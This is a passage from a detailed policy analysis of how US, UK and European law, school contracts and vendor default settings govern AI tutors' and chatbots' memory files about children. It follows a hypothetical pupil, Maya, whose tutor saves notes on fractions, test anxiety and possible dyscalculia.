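- The school has determined that it has a legitimate educational interest in the records, meaning that it needs them to do its job. The tutor may need Maya's recent maths scores, but not her disciplinary file.
- It is under the school's direct control in how it uses and maintains the records.
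- It uses the records only for the purpose for which the school released them, and does not pass them on unless a parent consents or another exception applies.

Direct control is a weaker condition than it sounds, because the Department accepts a contract, or in some cases the vendor's terms of service, as evidence of it. The school then controls Maya's memory file only in that the vendor has promised to follow its instructions. School staff may be unable to open the file or stop the tutor from writing a note about panic. If the vendor can also change the terms at any time, even that promise may give the school little control.

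The limit on use protects pupils more. A vendor that receives records under this exception generally may not sell them or reuse them for its own purposes, such as training a model for other customers. It may send Maya's work to the company whose model writes the replies if it does so on the school's behalf and an exception also covers that company. It may also disclose records without consent once it has removed everything that could identify a pupil. Removing those details is feasible for a table of how long each exercise took, but much harder for months of chat in which a child mentions her teacher, her chess team and her street.

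Parents learn little about these arrangements. Each year the school must tell them how it decides who counts as a school official, but it does not have to send Maya's father a list of vendors. Schools must also keep a log of who has obtained a pupil's records, but disclosures to school officials appear to be exempt, so the tutor might not be listed.

He also could not sue over a breach, because the Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that FERPA gives individuals no right to do so. The Department can investigate and ultimately withdraw federal money, but the school would lose that money, not the vendor. A vendor that wrongly passes on records mainly risks losing access to that school's records for at least five years. *The case for making edtech companies liable under FERPA* (2025) argues that Congress should make vendors directly responsible for their compliance. That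 would suit AI memory, because the vendor designs the software that writes the notes, and the school may not know what the notes contain.

### Whether the tutor's memory is an education record

FERPA protects Maya's memory file only if it is an education record. To be one, it must contain information directly related to a student, and a school or someone acting for the school must maintain it. All three notes meet the first requirement. The information doesn't have to be true or written by a person, so the guess about dyscalculia meets it as fully as the fractions note does.

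The second part depends on the word "maintained", which the Supreme Court interpreted in *Owasso Independent School District v. Falvo* (2002). A mother in Oklahoma had objected to pupils marking one another's work and calling out the grades. The Court ruled that those grades were not education records, at least until the teacher entered them in a gradebook. It reasoned that "maintained" suggests a record kept in a filing cabinet in the school's records room or "on a permanent secure database", and a pupil marking a classmate's quiz doesn't keep a record in either way.

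A memory file is close to the Court's second example because the vendor, acting for the school, stores the notes in a database so that the tutor can use them next week or next term. The fractions note also resembles an entry in a gradebook. *Falvo* left open whether FERPA protects grades once a teacher has them, but the Department and several lower courts have since concluded that it does.

A vendor could still argue that some of the data it holds falls outside the definition of education records. The Court in *Falvo* also described these as institutional records kept by a single central custodian, such as a registrar, and some lower courts have taken that literally. In *S.A. v. Tulare County Office of Education* (2009), a federal court in California held that emails about a pupil were education records only if staff had placed them in the pupil's permanent file. Raw chat transcripts in a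 vendor's logs look rather like those emails. The comparison is less convincing for the memory file, which the product organises by pupil and uses to adapt its teaching to each one.

FERPA also exempts notes that a teacher keeps in their sole possession and shows to nobody except a substitute. If a human tutor wrote "dyscalculia?" in a private notebook, the exemption would probably apply. The exemption does not cover the AI tutor's note, because school staff did not make it and the vendor can open the file.

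The Education Department currently reads the definition broadly. It has accused school districts of keeping plans for transgender pupils in separate files so that parents would not see them. *School Districts in Five States Face Probes Into Hiding Gender Information* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the Department argues a separate file does not take a record outside the law. California has sued over the Department's findings against it. The argument about separate files would also apply to a vendor's database. Under that argument, a school could not refuse to show Maya's father the tutor's notes on the ground that they are not in her official file.

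Suppose the school had instead chosen a tutor that deletes everything, including its logs, when Maya closes the window. Nobody would maintain a record of the session, so her father would have nothing to inspect and the vendor would have nothing to pass on later. If pupils could use the tutor without logging in, the school would not need to release any records. If the school uploaded a class list, it might treat names, year groups and email addresses as "directory information", which it may release without consent after giving parents notice and a chance to refuse.

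COPPA could still apply while Maya typed, since it covers collection as well as storage. And if her teacher copied a result from the tutor into the gradebook, the school would then have a record. A tutor without memory avoids most of the difficulties with FERPA, but it has to start over every lesson.

### School authorization under COPPA

FERPA's exception covers only what the school may release. The vendor also collects information directly from Maya each time she answers a question, and COPPA normally requires a parent's verifiable consent for that. Long-standing FTC guidance allows the school to consent as the parent's agent. This practice, called school authorization, is not listed as an exception in the COPPA Rule.

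FTC guidance limits a school's consent on a parent's behalf to the educational context. The vendor must collect the information for the use and benefit of the school, and for no other commercial purpose. It must give the school the notice it would otherwise give parents and, if asked, let the school review and delete the children's information. The FTC recommends that the school or district make the decision, not an individual teacher. It also suggests, but does not require, that schools pass the vendor's notices on to parents.

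Maya's school can therefore authorise a mastery record, and arguably the panic note if the tutor uses it to offer her untimed practice. It cannot authorise the vendor to use either one to sell revision courses to her family. The guidance limits the purposes for which a vendor may use information but not what the information is about. A guess that a child has a learning disorder can serve an educational purpose, so the guidance does not clearly prevent a school from authorising that. The school cannot authorise notes kept by Maya's home chatbot, even if she uses it for homework, because its maker keeps them for its own commercial purposes.

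In January 2024 the FTC proposed writing school authorization into the Rule. The vendor would have needed a written agreement that named the person giving the authorization, placed the vendor under the school's direct control, and set out how long it would keep the data. It could have used the data only for a "school-authorized education purpose", which included developing and improving the service if this was directly related to what the school had authorized. The vendor of an AI tutor might have relied on this wording to train the tutor's next version on pupils' chats without asking their parents.

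The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) left the proposal out of its 2025 amendments to avoid adopting rules that might conflict with upcoming changes to the FERPA regulations. The Education Department had said it intended to revise those regulations, including the provisions on releasing records to third parties without consent. In the meantime, the FTC would enforce COPPA in schools under its existing guidance.

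The Education Department then postponed its own proposal. EDUCAUSE's *Spring 2025 Regulatory Agenda Highlights* (2025) listed a target date of January 2026. According to Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026), the agenda the Department released on 4 July 2026 moved the date to September, and the planned subjects included the definition of education records and disclosures to vendors. At the end of August, The Bruman Group's *The Federal Update* (2026) still described the rule as one the Department intended to issue that year. The firm expected the rule to broaden the definition of an education record to cover all information that relates to a student and that a school maintains.

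A broader definition would strengthen the case that FERPA covers AI memory. But agendas are not binding, and the Department must consider comments on a proposal before it can adopt a final rule. Nixon Peabody also says the proposal might let parents sue schools. Such a provision would be legally doubtful, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that a regulation cannot create a right to sue that Congress did not.

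### The Edmodo case

The FTC's 2023 case against Edmodo shows how school authorization can fail. Edmodo ran a free online platform where teachers set up virtual classrooms, shared materials and gave assignments. According to the FTC, the company collected names, email addresses, dates of birth and persistent identifiers from children under 13, and used some of this information for advertising.

Edmodo relied on schools and teachers to authorise the collection but, the FTC alleged, did not give them the information they needed. Its terms of service made them "solely" responsible for complying with COPPA, although the Act places that duty on the company. The FTC treated this as an unfair practice, separate from the COPPA violations. Schools could not have authorised using the data for advertising in any case, because that is not an educational purpose.

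The order against Edmodo imposed a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company could not pay. It barred Edmodo from using children's information for non-educational purposes such as advertising or building user profiles. It also required Edmodo to delete any models or algorithms developed with information collected without a parent's consent or a school's authorization. Edmodo had already closed its US service by then, so the order mainly served as a warning to other vendors.

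The case did not involve an AI tutor, but a school that knows only that a tutor stores "chat content" is no better informed than Maya's father at a sign-up screen. The school is better placed, however, to demand a list of the kinds of notes the tutor can write and to refuse the product if the vendor has no such list.

### When a tutor asks about protected subjects

School authorization does not replace the consent that a school may need under the PPRA. The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) and Its Exceptions* explains that the PPRA requires a parent's consent before a pupil takes part in "a survey, analysis, or evaluation" that reveals certain information about the pupil or their family. That information includes political beliefs, religion, sexual behaviour, family income, and mental or psychological problems.

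A maths tutor can easily reach the last of these. Suppose it opens each session by asking pupils to rate how anxious they feel. Designers have a reason to add this question, because tutors like the one in *RegulaTutor* adapt to pupils' emotions as well as their knowledge. Regular questions about anxiety look much like a survey, and the answers could reveal a psychological problem. Maya's remark about timed tests is different if the tutor did nothing to prompt it.

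The dyscalculia note is harder to classify. The tutor did not ask Maya whether she had a disorder, but "analysis" and "evaluation" could describe software that draws a conclusion about a child from her answers. Psychiatrists' standard diagnostic manual lists difficulties with mathematics among the specific learning disorders, so the subject is arguably protected. But teachers evaluate pupils' difficulties constantly, and requiring a signed form each time would make teaching unworkable. It would be sensible to apply the PPRA to a tutor that screens children for disorders, but not to a note such as "weak on ratios".

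US special education law makes a similar distinction. A school needs a parent's informed consent before it first evaluates a child for a disability, but a teacher may screen pupils without consent to choose a teaching strategy. Maya's tutor could therefore give her number lines and extra time without asking her father, but the school would need his consent before using the tutor's note to begin a formal assessment.

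### The August 2026 letter

Until recently, a school's duties to parents when it surveyed pupils depended largely on whether the pupils had to answer. Under 2020 guidance from the U.S. Department of Education, a school giving a voluntary survey had to notify parents and let them opt out, but did not need their signatures.

In a letter to schools on 26 August 2026, the Department changed its position on mental health screenings and surveys on protected subjects. It will now treat them as required even if the school presents them as optional (Modan, 2026, *Mental health screenings, surveys require parental consent, Education Department says*). Schools must therefore obtain written consent before pupils take part and cannot rely on an opt-out, according to Ellerson Ng (2026, *USED Releases Guidance on Ed Tech in Schools and Annual Update*). The Bruman Group adds that the Department applies this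 to every survey in a school that receives Department funds, whether or not federal money paid for the survey.

The Department reasons that a child cannot easily refuse an adult in authority. Deseret News quotes its explanation that peer pressure, fear of repercussions or "a desire to please a favored teacher" may influence a pupil's decision. The same reasoning plausibly applies to software that a teacher assigns. Maya could reasonably assume that her teacher will see whether she skipped a question, even if she doesn't care about pleasing a tutor program.

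Whether the law supports the new position is less clear. Congress wrote separate rules for required and optional student surveys, and the Department's reading leaves the rule for optional surveys with little effect. A letter cannot amend a statute, so a court might well reject this interpretation.

On 2 December the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that parents must give permission for surveys that reveal certain sensitive information. The opinion is not binding, but Lumpkin (2026), in *Justice Department says schools must share gender identity records with parents*, notes that it indicates what the Justice Department will argue in court. Districts that depend on federal money still have reason to follow the opinion. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Education (2026) found that Burlington Public Schools had violated federal law by ignoring parents' requests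 to opt their children out of a survey, and it called on the district to submit future surveys with sensitive questions for review.

Gibbs reports that the Department also argues that the PPRA may require parental consent for some questions in individual pupils' gender support plans, not only for questionnaires given to a whole class. The same argument could cover questions that a tutor asks one child at a time. To avoid the problem, a school could have the vendor remove the mood check and stop the tutor from saving remarks about a pupil's mental health. A "skip" button would not be enough under the August letter.

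In the same letter, the Department reminded schools that FERPA, including its limits on passing records on, covers the information they give to contractors. The reminder undercuts any claim that pupils' records lose their protection when they leave the school's own computers, though it adds no new duty for the tutor's vendor.

### When a teacher uploads a pupil's work

A teacher can bypass all these decisions without meaning to. Suppose Maya's teacher pastes Maya's test paper into a chatbot on a personal account and asks for help with feedback. The school has not assessed the chatbot's maker as a school official and has no direct control over it. If the paper is an education record, the school official exception probably does not cover the disclosure. COPPA offers little protection because the company collected the information from an adult rather than from Maya.

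Memory makes this worse, because the chatbot may save "has a pupil, Maya, who panics in timed tests" in the teacher's memory file. That would be a third file with information about Maya, in an account that neither she nor her father can open. Removing her name before uploading the paper would reduce the risk, though an essay about her family could still identify her.

Schools can prevent much of this by giving teachers an approved account. In November 2026 Anthropic, which provides Claude for Teachers, signed a legally binding agreement with the American Federation of Teachers and its New York branch, in line with the AFT–Microsoft standard. Modan (2026) reports in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* that the company may use student and educator information only for authorised educational purposes, and that schools control how long it keeps the data and when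 it deletes it. These terms apply to Anthropic's existing agreements with school districts and are better evidence of direct control than a consumer product's terms of service. The school still has to decide which records teachers may upload and why the company needs them.

### Districts that refuse

A school district can also use its authority to ban AI. In September 2026, the two largest US districts, New York City and Los Angeles, announced bans on student use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students.

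If Maya attended a public middle school in either city, she could not use an AI tutor at school even if her father wanted her to. Such bans are also proxy decisions, and they override parents who would agree as well as those who would refuse. They prevent new memory files at school but do not affect the chatbot she uses at home. If she used it more as a result, more of her schoolwork would go to a company that has no contract with her school and no duty to use her information only for education.

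### Why European schools rarely ask for consent

European schools usually reach the same practical result without consent. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given. According to its explanatory text, this is unlikely where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organisation, particularly a public authority. If Maya's class uses the tutor in every maths lesson, her father may fear that refusing would leave her alone with a worksheet.

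In 2019, the Swedish data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor after a secondary school tested facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The school had asked for consent, but the authority found the consent invalid because the pupils depended on the school. Facial recognition is more intrusive than an AI tutor's record of a pupil's work on fractions, but the pupils would have depended on the school just as much if it had tested a tutor.

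State schools therefore usually rely on their public-interest task of providing education. The task must have a basis in law, and the school must need the data to carry it out. A mastery record for adaptive practice could meet these requirements. The panic note is harder to justify if the school could offer every pupil untimed practice. If the dyscalculia note is health data, the school also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, such as a law that allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest.

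A Danish decision limits what schools can do with pupils' data as part of their public task. In January 2024 Denmark's data protection authority considered the use of Google's laptops and classroom software in 53 municipalities. It accepted that schools could share pupils' data with Google so that the company could provide the teaching tools. But it found that the law on public schools did not allow them to share the data so that Google could improve its products or develop new ones. On the same reasoning, Maya's school could have a vendor maintain her learning record but could not give the vendor her chats to train its next model.

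According to guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, the Children's Code does not apply to schools, and it usually does not apply to a vendor that handles pupils' data only on a school's instructions. A vendor that uses the data for its own purposes may have to follow the Code. Vendors can therefore avoid some duties by leaving decisions about the data to the school, but the school then has to understand the product well enough to make those decisions.

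Parents in Europe can still object to data processing based on a public task, and the school must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. This gives them more say than American parents have under the school official exception, but only if they know that the memory exists.

### How much a school should decide

The practical case for letting schools decide is good. In a class of 25, if each family independently has a 90% chance of returning a consent form, the chance that all 25 forms come back is about 7%. If any are missing, the teacher must run two versions of most lessons or give up the tutor. Children whose parents work nights, read little English or distrust official letters would be the most likely to miss out, even though nobody had decided that the tutor was bad for them.

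Schools can also assess a product in ways that most parents cannot. In separate guidance on classroom technology in August 2026, the Education Department suggested that schools ask what learning problem a tool solves, who should use it and for how long, and what evidence there is that it works. A district can ask a vendor these questions, insist on contract terms and threaten to buy elsewhere, while a parent facing a sign-up screen can only accept or decline.

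But not every school has the staff to do this. The Department left the rules on classroom technology to states and districts. EdSurge's *Department of Education Issues Long-Awaited Edtech Guidance for States and Districts* (2026) quotes one researcher who wants a national minimum for student privacy. Without such a minimum, Maya's protection depends on where she lives and how carefully her district reads contracts.

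Schools also have their own interests in what an AI tutor remembers. Detailed notes might save staff time or help a school show that it supports struggling pupils, while the child bears most of the risk if a note is wrong or spreads. Parents are poorly placed to correct this imbalance. Powell (2025), a parent, complained in testimony to a House of Representatives committee that schools routinely survey pupils about their emotional states, and that most parents lack the time and legal background to challenge them. This is one critic's account, and it doesn't show how common the problem is.

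These objections are much weaker against a record of skills. Schools have long kept marks without asking parents' permission, and a teacher learns little from "weak on ratios" that a marked test wouldn't show. But a parent may know things that would change the meaning of a note about feelings or a possible disorder, such as a bad week at home or an earlier assessment. Schools also don't need these notes to run the lesson. Maya's school could authorise the record of skills for the whole class and have the vendor turn off the other two kinds of note unless a parent agrees to them. Pupils whose parents never return the form could still use the tutor.

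## What vendors decide through defaults and contracts

A parent or a school can turn off memory only if the vendor provides a switch. Until someone does, the vendor's default determines whether the product remembers a child. Defaults matter most for Maya's home chatbot. Its maker may not know that she is 12, and in Europe it may rely on legitimate interests instead of consent, so it may never ask her father anything.

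### How the main products start

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the settings that parents can manage after linking their account to their teenager's. Saved memories are on by default where the feature is available, although they may be off by default in some regions, which OpenAI does not name. The setting that lets OpenAI use the teenager's conversations to improve its models is also on by default.

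A parent and teenager can link their accounts only if both agree, and either can unlink them at any time. While the accounts are linked, the teenager cannot change the settings that the parent manages. If they are unlinked, OpenAI notifies the parent, who loses control of those settings. Linking never lets a parent read the teenager's conversations, so a parent deciding whether to leave memory on has to ask the teenager what they talk about.

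OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13. If Maya signed up anyway with a false birth year, the parental controls would help only if she and her father linked their accounts. OpenAI also estimates users' ages and applies its teen settings to those who seem under 18. That may shield Maya from some graphic content, but memory is on by default for teenagers too.

A parent who turns off ChatGPT's memory may not permanently prevent it from remembering a child's chats. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) said that ChatGPT would neither save nor use memories once a parent had turned the feature off. The company now describes the switch more narrowly, as controlling whether ChatGPT can use saved memories to personalise its answers. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that past chats stay in the account while memory is off, and that ChatGPT may draw new memories from them if someone turns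 it on again. If a father turned memory off in October, and his 14-year-old unlinked her account and turned it back on in March, ChatGPT could then create memories from the chats she had in between.

Parents could also misunderstand the switch for Health, a feature that lets users connect their health data to ChatGPT. Turning Health off deletes the connected data, but the teenager can still ask about health in ordinary chats. The switch also would not prevent a guess about dyscalculia, because that guess would come from chats about homework.

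Google made the opposite choice for minors. *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*, Google's announcement for Canada, told users that Gemini's memory of past chats would be on by default. But Google does not yet offer personalisation based on saved information and past chats to users under 18 or to school accounts. Children under 13 can use Gemini only if a parent enables it on a supervised account, and the parent can turn it off again at any time. Maya's father could therefore let her use Gemini without letting it personalise its answers from a memory of her.

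This protection works only if Google knows her age, and it may be temporary. According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, saved information is unavailable to under-18s "for now". A product can also keep old chats without using them to personalise its answers, so Google may still store information about her.

Both companies serve American teenagers under the same federal law, so neither the law nor the technology determines the default. Google's choice also weakens a legal argument for memory in the home. A company that relies on legitimate interests has to show that it needs the data, which is harder when a large competitor offers a chatbot to children without this feature.

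| Product | Who can use it | Memory for under-18s at the start | Who can change it | Can a school administrator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | Users aged 13 and over | On where available, but may be off in some regions | A linked parent, or the teenager if no parent has linked | No |
| ChatGPT, managed workspace | Members of the organisation | Varies by plan and workspace | The user, within the administrator's limits | Yes, for supported settings |
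| Gemini, personal account | Teenagers, and younger children if a parent enables it | Not offered | Nobody | No |
| Gemini, school account | Pupils whose school enables it | Not offered | Nobody | No |
| Microsoft's educational AI products, if the district has adopted the AFT–Microsoft standard | Pupils the school selects by grade, age and use | Not fixed by the standard | The school, and the pupil for their own memory | Yes |

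Meta AI, the assistant in Instagram and WhatsApp, accepts users aged 13 and over and can remember details from private chats. In October 2025 Meta announced controls that would let parents block its AI characters and see which topics their teenagers discussed with its AI. The assistant would stay available, and the announcement did not include a setting to turn off its memory.

Khan Academy gives children under 18 access to Khanmigo through a parent or a school, and those adults can read the chats. This is nearly the reverse of ChatGPT, where a linked parent controls the memory but cannot see the conversations. Reading the chats would let Maya's father discover that she had mentioned panicking, but it would also reduce her privacy. It might not show him a conclusion the software had drawn.

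### The Children's Code as a rule about defaults

In the UK, vendors have less freedom to choose. The Children's Code is a set of 15 standards that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, wrote under the Data Protection Act 2018. Companies have had to conform to it since September 2021. The ICO and the courts must take the Code into account when they decide whether a company has broken data protection law, though breaking the Code is not itself unlawful. A company that ignores the Code will find it hard to show that it has complied with the law. Fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

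The Code covers most online services that people under 18 are likely to use, even if adults are the main audience. A company must either establish its users' ages with a level of certainty appropriate to the risks or apply the Code to all users. The maker of a general chatbot must therefore follow the Code even if it doesn't know Maya's age, which would often exempt it from COPPA. The Code also protects a 15-year-old, even though British law allows someone that age to consent to data processing without a parent.

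Four of the standards bear directly on memory:

- **Best interests.** The company must treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration when it designs the service.
- **Default settings.** Settings must start at high privacy unless the company has a compelling reason for a different default, taking account of the child's best interests.
- **Data minimisation.** The company may collect and keep only what it needs for the parts of the service that the child is "actively and knowingly" using, and should offer separate choices about those parts.
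- **Profiling.** Options that use profiling must start off unless the company has a compelling reason to start them on. It must also protect the child from any harmful effects.

UK law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates something about a person, such as their health, interests or behaviour. "Weak on ratios" and "may have dyscalculia" are evaluations. The panic note is closer to a saved remark, but it becomes part of a profile once it affects how the chatbot treats Maya.

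A home chatbot that follows the Code should therefore leave its memory off until Maya turns it on. The standard would have little effect if being more helpful counted as a compelling reason for a different default, since most features that use personal data make a product more helpful. OpenAI would need a stronger reason to turn memory on by default for British teenagers.

The Code allows more room for a tutor sold directly to families. It accepts that some profiling is essential to a service. For adaptive practice, that covers the fractions note but not the other two. Even if Maya had turned memory on, the minimisation standard would count against the dyscalculia note, because she knows she is practising ratios but not that she is being assessed for a disorder.

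The main weakness is that companies apply these tests to themselves first. They must write a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks to children and how the company will reduce them. In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap over My AI, the chatbot in its Snapchat app. It provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to users, particularly those aged 13 to 17. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case without a penalty in May 2024, about a year after the chatbot became available to all Snapchat users.

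### School products and the 2025 Act

The Code usually exempts a vendor that acts only on a school's instructions, but it applies if Maya's father buys the tutor for her. The same tutor could therefore have its memory on by default at school but be required to have most of it off by default at home. The school still has to follow the UK GDPR, which includes a general duty to build data protection into its systems and their defaults. But the UK GDPR doesn't have the Code's specific rule that profiling must be off by default, so a school that wants this setting has to ask the vendor for it.

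The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 wrote part of the Code's approach into law, and most of the Act's data protection provisions took effect in February 2026. Companies whose online services children are likely to use must now consider how best to protect and support children when they design their data processing. They must also consider that children may be less aware of the risks and have different needs at different ages. A company that gives no thought to this now breaches the law as well as the Code.

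However, the new duty is less specific than the Code. A company could consider children's needs and still conclude that memory should be on by default, so the Code's standards on defaults and profiling remain more useful. The duty also covers the same kind of online service as the Code, so the gap for school products largely remains. During debates on the bill, ministers promised a separate code for educational technology, which could close that gap.

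The Act also lists "recognised legitimate interests", for which an organisation no longer has to weigh its own interests against the person's. The list includes safeguarding a child but not personalising a product. A chatbot company might rely on the safeguarding interest to keep a record of a child who appeared to be in danger. It would still have to weigh its interests against Maya's before keeping a note that she dislikes timed tests.

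The Department for Education's product safety standards for generative AI in schools and colleges in England are guidance for vendors and buyers, not law. On privacy, vendors should carry out an impact assessment, explain their use of data in language that suits the pupils' age, and confirm that they have a lawful basis before using personal data for commercial purposes, including training models. A school could use these standards to ask Maya's vendor why it needs each kind of note, and refuse to buy if the answer is poor. The standards are less help with defaults, because a vendor can assess and explain a memory feature thoroughly and still deliver it switched on.

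### What the AFT–Microsoft standard covers

No American federal law sets the defaults for a school's AI products, but some districts can now obtain protections by contract. The AFT–Microsoft standard is a memorandum of ten principles that a school district can add to its own agreement with Microsoft. The company signed it on 7 September 2026 with the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training centre for teachers. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the academy began as a $23 million partnership between the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and three AI companies, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies therefore help support the body that negotiates with them, though the memorandum's terms are stricter than ordinary consumer terms.

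The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) defines memory files as anything an educational product saves about a user between sessions so that it can "remember" it later. This includes facts, preferences, profiles and summaries of conversations. Information counts even if the pupil never stated it, so all three of Maya's notes qualify. COPPA leaves open whether a guess about a child counts as her personal information, but the contract avoids that question.

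Microsoft's agreement bars it from using memory files, or anything derived from them, to train or improve AI models, except for narrow safety and security purposes. The ban covers data Microsoft collected before signing and continues indefinitely after the agreement ends. By contrast, ChatGPT's default settings for teenagers at home allow OpenAI to use their memories to train and improve its models.

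The company may still use technical data to improve its products once it has removed details that identify pupils, but not to train generative models or profile individuals. Sparks points out that removing names does not guarantee anonymity. In one example, a teacher uploads a pupil's essay about a family holiday in Maine, and another teacher asks for help writing to a child whose parents decided to divorce after the same trip. Together with notes on reading support, these details could identify the pupil and reveal a disability and the divorce.

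The principles apply only to generative AI products that are designed and marketed mainly for education and that pupils or staff log in to under a school's agreement. They exclude general-purpose products for work, search or communication, even if a school has licensed them. Maya's home chatbot is clearly excluded, while her maths tutor would be covered if its vendor had signed. A general assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot is harder to classify, because a school may license it as part of its office software and pupils may use it for homework. Microsoft could argue that the principles don't apply to Copilot's memory, so a district that wants it covered should name the product in its contract.

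### Switches, deletion and parental consent

The vendor must let administrators turn memory off, or turn it off for them on request. Schools must also disable any memory that is not governed by their own retention and deletion settings or by equally protective ones. That duty would be difficult to enforce because, under a later clause, nothing in the standard obliges a district to change its existing settings. Memory that does follow the school's settings may be on by default.

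The standard prohibits long-term profiling of pupils unless the school approves it in writing. It does not distinguish such profiling from an ordinary memory file, which under the standard's definition can contain a profile. A district could rely on this clause to reject the dyscalculia note and keep the fractions note, but listing the permitted kinds of note in the contract would be safer.

Once a product keeps data about a pupil, the pupil has three powers:

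- **See it.** The pupil can view the saved data in plain language at any time.
- **Erase it.** The pupil can permanently delete memory files through clear and simple actions.
- **Turn it off.** The pupil can use the product without memory and keep access to the service.

For "younger students", a parent uses these powers through the school. The standard gives no age cutoff, so it isn't clear whether Maya could delete the panic note herself. The three powers also don't include correcting an entry. Maya or her father could erase "may have dyscalculia", but the tutor might write it again after her next run of mistakes, because no record would remain that the first guess was wrong.

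The third power has a drawback, because without any memory an adaptive tutor loses its estimate of Maya's skills along with the notes she dislikes. Under the standard, the vendor can't lock her out, but it isn't clearly required to offer a separate switch for each kind of note. Britain's Children's Code is better on this point because it calls for separate choices.

Erasing a student's data may also take months. After a school starts a deletion, the vendor has up to 180 days to remove the data from its active systems. Backup copies follow the vendor's own deletion cycle, which may also last up to 180 days, and the standard does not make clear whether the two periods run together or one after the other. If the school started deleting Maya's note on 1 September, the active copy could remain until 28 February, and a backup could remain until late August if the periods ran in sequence. By comparison,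 OpenAI says it keeps logs of deleted ChatGPT memories for up to 30 days. A district can and should negotiate a shorter period.

The standard divides responsibility for parental consent according to who controls the data. If the vendor is the controller and the law requires a parent's consent for a child under 13, the vendor must obtain it. If the vendor is only a processor, the school must obtain the consent or turn off the products that need it, and the vendor only has to provide a way to record which children have parental consent. Microsoft describes itself in the agreement as a processor and a school-authorized provider, so in practice the school is responsible for consent. But the contract cannot remove the duties that COPPA places on the company, as the FTC's case against Edmodo showed.

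The standard also prohibits companion features that encourage pupils to disclose sensitive information. This could stop a tutor from prompting remarks like Maya's about panic, but it offers less protection against the dyscalculia guess. The academy promises to teach educators not to use AI for psychological assessments of pupils or automated referrals to special education. That promise is about teacher training and does not clearly forbid the software from recording the guess.

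Microsoft negotiated an exemption for two of its public-speaking tools, Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, from the list of prohibited practices, which includes the rules on memory switches and consent. The company says these tools process only what they need to give coaching and show progress. A record of how a nervous child speaks in front of a class could still be sensitive.

### Who can enforce the standard, and who has signed it

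A district gets these protections only if it asks for them. Sparks reports that the terms apply to existing contracts from 1 November 2026, but Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, says districts can add them from that date without renegotiating. The memorandum likewise refers to customers who have opted in. A district that never hears of the standard keeps its old terms, so the same problem of defaults arises in district contracts.

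Once a district adds the terms, it can enforce them like the rest of its contract. It can seek damages, and it can end the contract if the vendor fails to fix a serious breach. The academy has its own remedies against the vendor, but it must normally allow time for a fix and consult senior managers before removing the vendor from the standard. The district or the academy can go to court immediately if unlawful use of pupils' data threatens serious harm.

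The memorandum gives Maya's father no comparable remedy, so he would have to persuade the school to act if the tutor did not delete a note at his request. The principles expire after two years unless the parties renew them, and a vendor may withdraw with 60 days' notice, although the bans on selling pupils' data and training models on it still apply.

Anthropic is the second company to have signed. Its agreement with the National Academy for AI Instruction took effect on 10 November 2026, as Modan reports, and AFT (2026) expects it to make the standard enforceable in thousands of schools. The agreement has the same definition of memory files and the same exclusion of general-purpose products. An important difference, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026), is that the terms apply automatically to Anthropic's existing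 agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, so those districts do not have to ask for them.

Claude for Teachers is for educators, so this agreement mainly protects what teachers enter about their pupils. It would cover a note such as "has a pupil, Maya, who panics in timed tests" if her teacher wrote it in the school's account, but not in a personal one, because Anthropic applies separate terms to its consumer products. Sparks adds that Anthropic clarified in August that teachers who uploaded pupils' work without further approval from their district might still breach FERPA.

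OpenAI has not announced that it has signed. In September the AFT was still negotiating with OpenAI, and Gioino (2026) reported that the unions wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to join next. The AFT does not treat the standard as enough for young children. In May it called for bans on AI that pupils use directly in elementary schools and on companion chatbots for everyone under 16.

### State laws and information carried across sessions

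Unlike the contracts, state laws apply whether or not a school or parent asks for protection. The first laws on companion chatbots dealt mainly with self-harm and emotional dependence, not memory. New York's law, in force since November 2025, defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a human relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and must remind users that they are not talking to a human. The law does not limit what information a companion may retain between sessions.

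California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, is similar in this respect. It covers systems that can sustain a relationship across many interactions. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take measures against sexually explicit content. An operator that meets these requirements can still keep all of Maya's notes.

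Some broader laws on children's data limit memory more. New York's Child Data Protection Act, in effect since June 2025, protects users under 18 if the company knows they are minors or aims its service mainly at minors. The company may process the personal data of users aged 13 to 17 only with their informed consent or if the processing is strictly necessary for a permitted purpose, such as providing what the user asked for. For younger children, the Act follows COPPA. A company whose chatbot remembered a known 14-year-old by default would need to show that the chatbot could not properly answer her without those memories. Gemini's treatment of minors suggests that this would be difficult.

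Maryland's Kids Code of 2024 borrows directly from Britain's children's code. Companies it covers must set children's privacy settings to high by default. They may not profile a child by default unless this is necessary for the part of the service the child is knowingly using, or they have a compelling reason that it serves the child's best interests. This restriction would rule out the homework chatbot's dyscalculia note more clearly than any of the chatbot laws would. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, has challenged the law in court.

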